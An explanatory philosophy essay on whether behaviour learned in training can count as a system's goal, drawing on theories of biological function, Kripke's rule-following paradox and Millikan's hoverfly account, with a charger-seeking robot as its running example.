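# Can a behaviour that nobody designed be a goal that a trained system is supposed to pursue?

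## What does it mean to say that a system is supposed to do something?

People say that a heart is supposed to pump blood, that a smoke alarm is supposed to sound when there is smoke, and that a navigation program is supposed to find a short route. Each statement assigns a purpose, which sets a standard that the thing may fail to meet. The study of purposes is called teleology, and philosophers disagree about which facts make such statements true. This disagreement matters in practice for machine learning. Engineers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line. The network acquires it through training, and often does things that nobody planned. It may be supposed to do some of these things and merely happen to do others.

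Suppose engineers train a wheeled robot to find its charger by rewarding it each time it docks. A green lamp stands beside the charger in every training room, and after thousands of attempts the robot docks quickly from anywhere in the room. Then someone moves the lamp to the far end of a corridor, and the robot drives past the charger and stops at the lamp. When it starts from another spot, it steers around boxes and reaches the lamp again. The lamp could be the robot's goal, so that it is doing well at something its makers never intended, or the charger could still be its goal, so that it is making a mistake. The robot could also have no goal and simply roll towards green light.

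The robot stopped at the lamp on Tuesday, which is a fact about what it did. Its dispositions are facts about what it would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Enough tests would establish the robot's dispositions, but not whether it was getting anything right. The heart is the standard illustration. It pumps blood and makes a thumping sound at every beat, but pumping is what it is for, and the sound is a by-product. A heart would be no worse as a heart if it pumped silently, but it would be failing if it thumped without moving any blood.

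A thing can be supposed to do something it usually fails to do. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the example of a mating display, which is for attracting a mate even though the typical display may well fail to attract one. A more careful proposal is that a thing is supposed to do whatever it does under normal conditions, but Millikan objects that this depends on what "normal" means. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. If normal conditions are the average conditions for mice, then if every mouse but one were thrown into outer space, the main thing the remaining mouse would be disposed to do under normal conditions is explode. If they are the conditions best for survival, they include a world without cats. And if they are the conditions in which a mouse works properly, the definition is circular,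 because "properly" is the word it was meant to explain.

### Three accounts of function

From here on, a function is what a part or trait is for. One family of accounts explains a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973, and again in 1976, that a thing has a function when it is there because of what it does. He did not mean that earlier things of the same kind had done it. Millikan does mean this, and she denies that her analysis overlaps with his at all. Roughly, she holds that a heart has the function of pumping because it descends, by a long chain of copying, from hearts that pumped, and exists partly because they did. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends a closely related view. Her definition for physiology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces, says that an organ's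 function is what organs of its type did that helped the creature's ancestors pass on their genes, and that thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Pumping meets both conditions, but thumping, which hearts also do, meets neither. Functions of this sort are called selected-effect functions.

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought it was a mistake to explain why a thing is there by what it does, because what a heart does now did not cause it to be there. He argued that functions instead explain how a larger system manages to do something. On his definition, a part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if the part can do F in that system and the analysis correctly explains the capacity to do G partly by appeal to that fact. An assembly-line worker's function is whichever of his abilities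 is used to explain the line's output. The heart is a pump relative to an analysis of how the body transports food, oxygen and waste. Cummins allows that it could also be a noise-maker, if someone explained a psychological disposition by its regular thump. He also considers an analysis that adds up the noises of the separate organs to explain the total noise of the circulation. He accepts that this analysis is true but says it is hardly worth calling functional, because the parts' capacities are scarcely simpler than, or different from, the capacity they explain. On his view, then, it can be more or less appropriate to talk about functions.

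An artefact's function seems to come from the intentions of whoever made or uses it. A trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. Cummins accepts this way of talking about artefacts but sets it aside for science, because brains and organisms have no designers. His example is the upright piece of a sundial, which is there because someone believed it would cast a useful shadow, not because of the shadow itself. Use can also give an object a function without design. If a block of stone falls by chance onto an old mosaic and the local people tell the time by it for centuries, then telling the time is its function. For an AI system, we can call what people design, deploy or use it to do its deployment function, whatever they trained it on.

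The accounts disagree about things that do not work. In the sense the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a function allows malfunction if a thing can keep the function while lacking even the disposition to perform it. Selected-effect functions allow malfunction because disease does not change a heart's ancestry. Intended functions allow it too. A can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it is still a can opener, and Millikan adds that this is true even of one built on an entirely new principle that has never worked. On Cummins's definition, a part must be capable of doing F to have the function of doing F, so a heart that can no longer pump at all has lost that function and cannot count as failing at it.

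Some supporters of the causal-role view answer that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* summarises a more recent answer from Brandon Conley, that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. This describes a weak heart well, which still pumps, but too little. It is less convincing for the dead can opener, because someone has to say which things count as similar. Millikan had already asked which present properties a useless can opener must share with a working one, and thought the question plainly absurd. Looking similar is not enough, because a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being a defective one.

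Defining function by a history of selection excludes traits that are useful but new. Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium in which a new mutation makes it possible to digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps at once, but selection has not yet had time to act, so on the selected-effect account it has no function. Millikan considers a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person, formed by accident. Its heart would beat and its eyes would work, but on her account neither would have a purpose. She accepts this result because her definition is meant to explain what purpose is, not how people recognise it, just as the discovery that water is H₂O explained what water is. The double would be like fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. That is a fair reply about a creature that will never exist, but it is less convincing for the bacterium, because useful mutations do occur, and so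 do useful behaviours that no ancestor showed.

### Functions and goals

A heart has a function, but it would be odd to say that it has a goal. A goal is an outcome that a whole system's actions are for. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts a household thermostat as a goal-directed system and says the function of its bimetallic strip is to gauge temperature. "Purpose" covers both functions and goals.

One theory connects the two by holding that a part performs a function exactly when it contributes to a goal of the system. Dong and Piccinini defend a version for living things. They name four goals (survival, development, reproduction and helping others) and treat functions as regular contributions to them by parts of a given type. On this view, a neuron has the function of passing signals but not of producing heat, and the new bacterial trait has a function from the start. The theory also allows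 for malfunction, which is a failure to contribute at the appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. But it can't identify functions until the system's goals are specified. The list of goals is plausible for organisms because populations that did not pursue them would not last. Nobody has such a list for the robot in the corridor, where the dispute is over whether its goal is the charger or the lamp.

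It is safer, then, to treat whether something has a function and whether a system has a goal as separate questions. Every circuit in a pocket calculator has a function, but few people would say that the calculator has a goal. Clouds have the role of producing rain in the water cycle. On Cummins's definition, this arguably makes producing rain their function, whereas Millikan says that clouds have no purpose and so, in a different sense of the word, no function. Tugby, however, thinks the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system. Similarly, something inside the robot may have the function of detecting green light without the robot having the goal of reaching the lamp. The robot's ability to steer round boxes is some evidence that it has a goal. But on Millikan's view, such flexibility is only a sign of purpose and not what purpose consists in, just as red litmus paper is a sign of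 acid and not what makes something acidic.

### What people specify when they train a network

A neural network is a large formula that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image, into output numbers, such as commands to a vehicle's wheels. It does this by multiplying and adding the inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has many billions. The weights usually start out random, so the outputs are useless at first.

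To improve a system's outputs, engineers define a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. A method called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The new weight is *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *w* is the current weight, *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size.

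For example, a network with one weight might output *w* times its input. The input is 2, the desired output is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, so the error is 4, and the loss, taken here as the square of the error, is 16. The rate of change of the loss with respect to *w* is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Repeating the step brings *w* closer to 3. Real training does the same for all the weights together, over a very large number of examples.

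This example is supervised learning, in which people supply inputs along with the right outputs. In reinforcement learning there are no right outputs to copy. The system acts, a rule written by people or a program assigns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights. The robot need not sense it, and can run without it once training stops.

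Language models go through several such stages. Developers first train them to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the one that followed. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned something. Developers may fine-tune a model on sample answers written by people, which is supervised learning again. They may also use reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from human ratings, from a second model that predicts those ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests.

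People choose the layout of the network, the data, the loss or reward, and how long training lasts. They do not choose the values of the weights, so they do not choose the mechanism by which the finished network gets its results. For the robot, the engineers wrote a reward something like "one point for docking, otherwise nothing". Recognising the charger by its shape and steering by green light led to the same place in every training room and could earn exactly the same points, so the reward could not favour either method. Which one emerged depended on other things, such as the starting weights and how much easier it is to pick out a bright lamp than a grey box across a room.

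The robot at the end of the corridor is making a mistake if we judge it by the engineers' intentions. A causal-role analysis can explain, part by part, how it got there, but gives us no grounds for calling the result an error. The selected-effect account gives no answer until someone shows that training is enough like natural selection to confer functions. Even then, we would have to choose whether the robot is supposed to reach the charger or the lamp, because docking earned the reward, but the robot docked by steering by the lamp, and both goals fit every rewarded run equally well.

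## Why is behaving in line with a rule not the same as following it?

A person's arithmetic can be as ambiguous as the robot's route to its charger. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, discusses a pupil from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Given the order "+2", the pupil correctly writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he doesn't understand what is wrong. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was in line with the rule "add two", but also with "add two up to 1000, then add four" and any number of other rules.

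A thing coincides with a rule when it behaves as the rule says but does not have the purpose of conforming to it. Any stretch of behaviour coincides with endless rules, including some that nobody has thought of. Someone who follows a rule, by contrast, can break it by mistake. The pupil's 1004 is a mistake if he was following "add two", but correct if he was following the longer rule. Something has to make it true that he was following one rule and not the other, and it is hard to say what.

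### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned this into a general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (a phrase highlighted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*) rather than as his own view.

Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Most people have added larger ones, but everyone has some limit, and the argument works with any limit. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she had always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

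- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125, but quus gives 5 because neither number is less than 57. The woman's answer of 125 is therefore right if she meant plus and a mistake if she meant quus. The sceptic asks her to name the fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus.

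She may appeal to any fact she likes. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, stresses that the sceptic allows her complete knowledge of her past behaviour, mind and body. If she still can't find a fact that settles what she meant by "plus", then no such fact exists, because she can't have forgotten it or lack evidence for it. In that case, she meant nothing in particular by the word.

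Her past sums do not help, because they form a finite list and infinitely many functions agree with any finite list. If the list were longer, the sceptic would only have to choose a number higher than 57.

A speaker might say that what she had in mind settles which rule she was following. Kripke tests this reply with the word "green" and Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought* (Fowke, 2009) gives a version in which "grue" applies to green things before now and to blue things from now on. Suppose she learned "green" by picturing a green patch and resolving to use the word for anything of the same colour. The patch was then both green and grue, so the picture is equally compatible with calling blue things "green" from now on. If she insists that she meant "the same colour", the sceptic can reply that she meant "the same schmolor", a relation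 he defines so that green things before now match blue things from now on. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) recalls Wittgenstein's remark that a picture in the imagination is no different here from a drawing on the table, since neither comes with a way of using it.

Further instructions have the same weakness. Perhaps she once told herself to go on in the same way as before. The sceptic in Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) replies that by "same" she meant "quame", where doing the quame means going on in the odd way. She could add an instruction for interpreting the first, but that instruction would need interpreting too, and so on without end.

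She also can't solve the problem by appealing to her wishes or intentions, because an action can accord with a desire just as it can accord with a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of someone who wants to smoke a Bolivar Number 3, a desire that smoking a Café Crème does not satisfy. If no fact settles which rule a person is following, there may also be no fact about what she wants, so the problem applies to goals as much as to arithmetic.

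### What she would have said

The most natural reply is that the woman was disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked her. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum. The reply looks promising because dispositions, unlike her past use, cover cases that have never come up.

Kripke's first objection to the dispositional view is that people are disposed to make mistakes. A woman who is disposed to forget to carry the 1 when adding 68 and 57 will answer 115. If she means whatever function fits her dispositions, then she means one whose value for this pair is 115, and her answer is correct. Boghossian makes the same point about a man who is disposed to apply the word "horse" to horses and also, on a dark night, to cows that look like horses. On the dispositional view, his word means "horse or cow". Millikan argues that appealing to people's disposition to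 correct themselves doesn't solve the problem, because they are also disposed to change right answers to wrong ones, as she often does with long columns of figures, and to accept bad corrections from others.

A second objection is that dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers numbers of any size. Some numbers are too long for a human brain to take in, so the woman has no disposition to give their sum. Boghossian is not persuaded, because every disposition shows itself only if nothing interferes. Nobody would survive a journey to Alpha Centauri to call the horses there "horses", but people could still have the disposition to do so. Following Jerry Fodor, he points out that physicists accept the laws of ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But he admits that some idealisations go too far. A tortoise can't overtake a hare, even though it would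 if it were much bigger and faster. He knows of no general principle that separates good idealisations from bad ones, and concludes only that Kripke has not shown this one to be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make the stronger objection that the extended dispositions don't exist, not just that we don't know what they are.

The objection that Kripke thought most important would apply even to someone who never made a mistake and never died. Her dispositions determine only what she will answer, not what she should answer given what she means by "plus". Kripke imagines someone who responds to a meaningless sign, "\*", with whatever number comes to mind. If everything has a cause, this person would give exactly one answer for each pair of numbers. His dispositions are therefore as definite as anyone's with "+", yet none of his answers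 is right or wrong. Ginsborg says something similar about salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water but is not doing as it ought when it dissolves.

### Ideal conditions

The best defence of dispositions is to count only some of them. On this proposal, the woman means the function she would compute under ideal conditions, when she is not tired, drunk or distracted. Answers like 115 then don't count, because they result from interference. The proposal might also account for the difference between what she will answer and what she should answer, because her ideal answer would be a standard that her actual answer could fail to meet. Boghossian allows that this could work if someone could show, without begging the question, that ideal conditions are those in which her mind functions properly.

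It is hard to say what the conditions are. We cannot define them as the conditions in which she adds correctly, because that would assume the rule that the definition was supposed to identify. The sceptic will say that she is a quadder who is at her best when she answers 5. Millikan objected to "normal conditions" in the case of the mouse for a similar reason, because "working properly" was what needed explaining.

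Boghossian argues that no better description is available. The defender needs a set of conditions, O, for which the following holds for any person S and any concept R:

O → (S judges that *x* is R → *x* is R)

When O holds, S judges that something is R only if it is R. O must rule out every error without mentioning meanings, beliefs or anything else that has content, since content is what the theory is meant to explain. He argues that nothing can meet both demands.

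His example is a man who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He could come to think so in countless ways. He may believe that magpies look like that, or that all the birds nearby are magpies, or that the Pope is always right and has said that this one is a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything he sees could lead him to almost any conclusion. Conditions that rule out error must therefore rule out every combination of beliefs that could mislead him, and there may be infinitely many. To say that none of these combinations is present, one has to say what makes a state of the man's brain a belief about magpies or about the Pope, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

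This is a serious objection to theories of human thought, although Boghossian describes it as the beginning of a sketch. It relies on how a person's beliefs support one another, so it has less force against something that reacts to a stimulus with no beliefs in between, though such a thing would still need a standard for its reactions to meet. Broome (2012) still defends a dispositional account for people. He argues that following a rule is acting in accordance with a particular disposition, more complex than those Boghossian considers.

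### Agreement with other people

In his own answer, Kripke concedes to the sceptic that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that she did, and what they gain by saying it. In his example, Smith judges that Jones means addition only if Jones's answers agree with the ones Smith is inclined to give. If Jones keeps giving answers like 5, Smith concludes that he does not mean addition, or no longer does. People who check one another in this way can use "wrong" to mark an answer that disagrees with everyone else's. The word has no use for a person considered entirely alone, because she can compare her answers only with her own inclinations. Kripke concludes that nobody considered in isolation could mean anything by a sign.

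This is a fair description of what happens in a classroom, but communities make mistakes too. Crispin Wright proposed in a 1980 book that being correct is agreeing with the community, and that the community itself has no standard to meet. Boghossian replied that if a cow on a dark night can fool one man into calling it a horse, it can fool 17,000 people just like him. On Wright's proposal, their shared mistake would be correct by definition, and "horse" would mean "horse or cow".

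Kripke's version is more cautious because it says only when people may call an answer wrong, not what makes it wrong. Boghossian thinks it gets the order of explanation backwards. If Smith knew he was drunk, it would be absurd for him to demand that Jones agree with him. Smith wants Jones to agree with him when Smith is adding reliably, which amounts to wanting Jones to give the sum. But then he can judge Jones by the sums alone, without comparing Jones's answers with his own. Wright (1984) also accepts that, when it comes to objective meaning, the community ultimately does no better than a person speaking a private language.

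The concession to the sceptic may also not make sense. If it means that every statement of the form "this sentence means that *p*" is false, then no sentence has a meaning, but a sentence without a meaning can't be false. Kripke avoids this by saying that such statements do not report facts. Boghossian answers that whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are none about truth either. Yet the claim that some sentences do not state facts only makes sense if truth is a real property that those sentences can't have.

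He concludes that there are facts about meaning and that they don't reduce to facts of any other kind. Kripke had called this option "desperate" because it leaves it completely mysterious what kind of state meaning something is. What someone means by "plus" is also an excellent guide to what she will say next, as a disposition would be, and Ginsborg points out that a theory that treats meaning as basic has trouble explaining why.

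### The child who says 42

Ginsborg looks for a position between the two. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people and responding to their corrections, as children learn to count by ones. The child reaches 40 and says "42". Someone asks whether she shouldn't have said 43. She may not know what "40 plus 2" means, or what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. She can still be surprised by the question and insist that 42 comes next.

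Ginsborg compares the child who says 42 with a parrot that a trainer has taught to say "green". Even if its lessons used only green objects that were opaque and inedible, the parrot will normally say "green" when it sees a green apple or a translucent green cup. The lessons alone don't determine this response, which also depends on the parrot's innate tendency to extend them in one way rather than another. The child too says 42 because of her training and a similar natural tendency. Unlike the parrot, she takes 42 to be the appropriate thing to say. She takes it to fit what came before, without relying on a rule she already recognises. Ginsborg calls this "primitive normativity".

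Ginsborg then adds this primitive sense of appropriateness to the dispositional view. The woman means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and, each time she does so, takes her answer to be appropriate in this sense to how she has used "plus" before. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough for her answer to count as a mistake. Salt has no such attitude to dissolving, so it cannot make a mistake.

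The main difficulty is that a child who says 43 can be just as sure as the child who says 42, and neither can cite a rule. Ginsborg answers that their positions differ because we find it more intuitive that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and the bare possibility of other intuitions does not undermine ours. She argues similarly about a child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The first four numbers are the neighbours of 3 and 7, the first two Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two), and the next four are the neighbours of the next two, 31 and 127. Ginsborg says that this child owes us an explanation, whereas a child who says 10 does not. Most people would agree, but the fact that our way of continuing seems correct to us does little to answer the sceptic, who wanted to know what makes it correct.

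Ginsborg also assumes that the objections about error and finitude can be met, so Boghossian's argument about ideal conditions, if it works, threatens her position too. And she assumes that the child can think "this is appropriate", although the sceptic doubts whether any thought has a definite content. She accepts this and treats that one thought as a special case. Haddock (2011), in *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'*, questions whether she escapes the sceptic's regress, and *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* finds no reason to prefer her view to views that treat meaning as basic.

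### Between coinciding and obeying

Boghossian notes that following a rule, in the ordinary sense, is something a person does intentionally. A chess player who castles knows what the rule requires and checks that the position on the board allows it. Following a rule in this way takes thoughts that already have content, so it can't be how all thoughts get their content. Wilfrid Sellars had raised a similar problem about language in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would first need a second language in which to understand those rules, and a third for the rules of the second, so nobody could ever begin. But it is also unsatisfactory to say that speakers merely happen to conform to the rules. Someone who guesses the answers to ten sums and gets them all right also happens to conform to the rules of addition, but the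 fact that his answers fit those rules plays no part in explaining why he gave them.

Sellars's solution is that behaviour can occur because it fits a pattern, even if whoever produces it has no idea of the pattern. His example is the dance of a honeybee that has found food. Each turn and wiggle occurs because it belongs to the dance, but the bee doesn't have the dance in mind. Bees now make these movements because dances made up of them helped earlier groups of bees survive.

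Learning can do the same within one lifetime. In *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Auerbach quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of "pattern-governed" behaviour: it shows a pattern because training has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and weakened the tendency to do otherwise, not because anyone intends it to show the pattern. For example, a toddler's parents smile when she says "green" on seeing a green spoon and correct her when she says it on seeing a blue one. She soon says "green" in the right places because doing so fits the pattern her parents encouraged, and she doesn't have to know the rule, even if her parents do.

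An adult can be in the same position. Fowke observes that people who can swim keep more air than usual in their lungs when they breathe out. Most have never heard the rule "do not fully exhale", but they keep to it because doing so is part of how they stay afloat. They can also get it wrong and sink a little. Their behaviour does more than happen to match the rule, but unlike the chess player, they are not knowingly obeying it. If a teacher later puts the rule into words, they can knowingly obey it too.

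Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves and transitions that, on his view, give words their meaning. A more basic problem is that the toddler's parents corrected her a finite number of times, and every correction fitted "grue" as well as "green". Training explains why she speaks as she does, but it strengthened both patterns equally. The sceptic can also ask whether her parents meant green or grue, so appealing to what they had in mind does not help, and the bee has no teacher at all. Millikan's division of cases also allows for conforming on purpose to a rule that nobody has expressed, and she uses evolutionary history to determine which rule that is.

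## How can evolution make one rule the rule a creature is supposed to follow?

Millikan argues that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it. If the woman who means addition by "plus" answers 115, she has failed to achieve one of her purposes. On this view, the difference between what she will answer and what she should answer is the ordinary difference between what someone does and what they aimed to do. Kripke's problem then becomes the problem of what it is to have a purpose.

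People often set themselves a purpose in words, as when someone tells herself to carry the 1. But she also has to understand those words in a certain way. If she had to tell herself how to understand them, that instruction would need another, and so on without end, which is the regress the sceptic relied on. Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes must be unexpressed. She revives the verb "to purpose" for having such purposes, because "intend" suggests that someone has thought about what she intends.

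Behaviour can conform to a rule in three ways. It may merely coincide with the rule, as the woman's early sums coincide with quus. A person may purposely follow a rule that someone has expressed, as a cook follows a recipe. Or a creature may have an unexpressed purpose of conforming to a rule and fulfil it, which Millikan calls competence. The cook needs competence too, because she has to react to the recipe's words in the right way. Millikan proposes that unexpressed purposes are biological purposes, of the same sort as the heart's purpose of pumping blood.

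### The hoverfly's turn

Males of many species of hoverfly spend much of the day hovering in one spot, which keeps their flight muscles warm, and dart after any female that passes. They also dart after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges. The biologists Collett and Land, whose 1978 study Millikan quotes, found that a male makes one turn and then accelerates in a straight line to intercept his target, rather than turning towards it and tracking it.

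A single turn is enough because females are so alike. They are all about the same size, so a male first sees each of them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at a constant rate of 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With all this fixed, the right direction depends only on where the female's image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving:

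turn = image angle − (angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

The image angle is how many degrees the image is off centre, and the angular velocity is its speed across the retina in degrees per second. For an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130. The minus sign means that the male turns 130 degrees away from the side the image is on. Adding 180 instead gives 230 degrees, a longer turn in the opposite direction to the same heading.

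If a female is flying straight at a male, her image stays still on his retina, so the formula makes him turn his back on her and set off in the direction she is already going. Turning away still lets him meet her, because she is much faster than he is at first. At these speeds, she catches up with him a little over a tenth of a second later.

It seems very unlikely that the fly calculates any of this or represents the rule to itself. It has inherited a mechanism that turns it by the right amount. Similar mechanisms helped its male ancestors to mate because they produced turns that fitted the formula. Millikan concludes that conforming to the formula is a purpose of the mechanism, and therefore of the fly. The mechanism's sudden movements may also attract predators, but that isn't one of its purposes, because it doesn't help to explain why hoverflies still have the mechanism. Similarly, a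 blink covers the eye and briefly points the eyelashes at the navel, but only covering the eye is its purpose.

Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, quote a more exact version of Millikan's definition, which she still calls rough. In this version, the earlier things must have performed the function partly because they had the properties that their later copies share. A second clause covers new things that older mechanisms produce, and Millikan applies it to what animals learn.

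### The quoverfly

The history of hoverflies is finite, so a sceptic can treat it the way Kripke's sceptic treats the woman's sums. Suppose that no female's image has ever moved clockwise across a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase in history then also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, under which the male turns according to the formula unless the image is moving clockwise at a speed in that range, in which case he stays where he is.

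For Millikan, a rule is among a creature's purposes only if conforming to it explains the successes of the creature's ancestors. If a rule only had to fit those successes, a male who met the first such image would be supposed both to turn and to stay put. The exception adds nothing to the explanation, just as the colour of Millikan's red, fur-lined coat adds nothing to the explanation of why it keeps her warm.

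Millikan then supposes that, because of how the mechanism has to work, all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for exactly these speeds. The quoverfly rule now fits both their dispositions and their past successes. Millikan still denies that following it is their purpose, because staying put at such moments never helped any ancestor reproduce. A male who does so falls short of the original rule, even though every other male would do the same.

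The comparison with the coat is weaker here. An explanation of how the mechanism works would have to mention the blind spot, so the exception is irrelevant only to explaining how males caught females. Millikan has a reason to care about how they caught females, since doing so kept the mechanism in existence. If she is right, a purpose can cover cases that its owner cannot handle. This would help with Kripke's objection that some numbers are too long for a human brain to take in.

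Millikan's argument also assumes that the quoverfly rule really is the more complicated of the two. Someone could invent a verb, "to quurn", meaning to turn according to the formula except at those speeds. The quoverfly rule would then be simply "quurn", and the original rule would need the exception. Millikan admits she is assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or between laws of nature and regularities that merely happen to hold. She does not defend this assumption, because she aims to solve Kripke's problem, not to defend common sense about what the world contains.

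Yablo (2011), in *Naturalistic Reduction*, objects that the account rests on strong claims about what "really" explains reproductive success, and asks why the quoverfly rule doesn't explain it. Millikan can't answer without relying on her assumption about what explains success. But anyone who thinks that salt dissolves because of its chemistry, and not because it either has that chemistry or exists on a Tuesday, makes a similar assumption.

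Even if we accept natural properties, we still need evolution, because the fact that plus is a less artificial function than quus isn't enough to make plus what the woman means. Kripke describes a man who responds to a meaningless sign with whatever number comes to mind. Some functions that fit his answers are less artificial than others, yet none of his answers is right or wrong. Evolutionary history is meant to explain why there is a standard at all, and the assumption about natural properties then helps to determine which standard it is.

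### Competence and the wind

Suppose a gust of wind spins a male hoverfly round just as a female passes, and he ends up facing the way the rule requires. He has the purpose of conforming to the rule, and he has conformed to it, but he has not shown competence, because the wind turned him. When his ancestors turned correctly, it was generally because signals from their retinas passed through their nerves to their muscles. Millikan calls this the normal explanation of their success. A creature shows competence when its own success has the same kind of explanation.

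A blind male hoverfly has no disposition to conform to the rule, because nothing that passes in front of him makes him turn. Conforming is still one of his purposes, because it is what the mechanism he inherited as a male hoverfly is for. A healthy male that has only just become an adult has the purpose too, before he has ever chased anything. All hoverflies are disposed to be squashed when someone steps on them, but this isn't a purpose of any of them. Purposes therefore provide a standard that a creature's actual behaviour may fail to meet, which Kripke thought dispositions could not do.

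A person may know how to sharpen a drill bit and still fail because her hands are too cold or someone jogs her elbow. For Millikan, competence requires only that she would succeed in some normal conditions. Ryder and colleagues explain that normal conditions are roughly those one has to mention in a minimal, general explanation of how the thing did its job in the past. They need not be common. Because this definition does not use the idea of working properly, it avoids the circularity that Millikan found in the case of the mouse.

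### Females, pebbles and birds

Millikan calls the formula a proximal rule because it is about how the fly should respond to its immediate input, a spot moving across its retina. Conforming to it is a means of conforming to the distal rule "If you see a female, catch it," which is about an outcome in the world. The hoverfly has the purpose of conforming to both rules because its ancestors reproduced only when they caught females, and they normally caught them by turning according to the formula.

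A healthy male conforms well to the proximal rule, which depends mostly on his own body. He conforms less well to the distal rule because he can't control the wind, the female's size and speed, or whether she is willing to mate. Catching her is still his purpose, just as reaching an ovum is what a sperm's tail is for, even though very few sperm reach one.

The male's behaviour also very reliably fits a third rule, which is to chase anything that takes up about half a degree of his field of view, whether it is a female, a bird or a plane. Millikan calls this the overkill rule, and denies that conforming to it is one of the male's purposes, because chasing pebbles never helped a hoverfly to reproduce. When a male darts after a distant bird, he turns competently according to the formula, but he is chasing a bird only by accident. His movement may alert the bird, which may then eat him. Fulfilling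 a biological purpose can therefore be bad for the animal, and the rule that best predicts what an animal will do need not be one that it is supposed to follow.

Different proximal rules can serve the same distal one. Male houseflies catch females by tracking them, whereas male hoverflies plot an interception. Millikan thinks that identifying abilities with dispositions means missing what the two species have in common. Strictly speaking, an animal has simple dispositions only towards what reaches its body, because what happens further away depends on what lies in between. But it would be absurd to conclude that hoverflies have no ability to catch females.

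Millikan makes the same point about language, against Michael Dummett and Hilary Putnam. They held that understanding a sentence must be something like knowing what evidence would justify asserting it, and cannot be grasping what would make it true. Millikan replies that they were treating understanding as a set of dispositions, which could only connect sentences with evidence. On her account, a sincere speaker's distal purpose is to say "It is snowing in Atlanta" only if it is snowing in Atlanta, and responding to evidence in certain ways is the proximal means. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could therefore follow the same distal rules of English as other people while relying on very different evidence.

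This also gives Millikan a simpler account of error than the appeal to the community. In jackstraws, a player has to pick up one straw without moving the others, and her success does not depend on anyone agreeing that she has done it. Similarly, a speaker whose purpose is to say what is true fails if she says something false, even if everyone around her believes it.

Millikan extends the account to everything people intend. She argues that if ordinary intentions were not biological purposes, the system of belief, desire and inference would produce them only as a by-product of doing something else, and it is hard to think what else that system could be for. This is a good reason to think that forming intentions is a function of the brain, but it doesn't show how evolution could give a particular intention its content, especially when no ancestor ever had one like it.

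### What is the frog supposed to catch?

The overkill rule is easy to reject because male hoverflies chased pebbles as well as females, and only chasing females helped them reproduce. In 1990, Jerry Fodor described a case in which history doesn't distinguish between the candidate rules in this way. A frog feeds itself by snapping at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Suppose, unrealistically, that all the flies around it are small, dark, moving things and that all the small, dark, moving things are flies. In that case, snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things did, because they were the same snaps.

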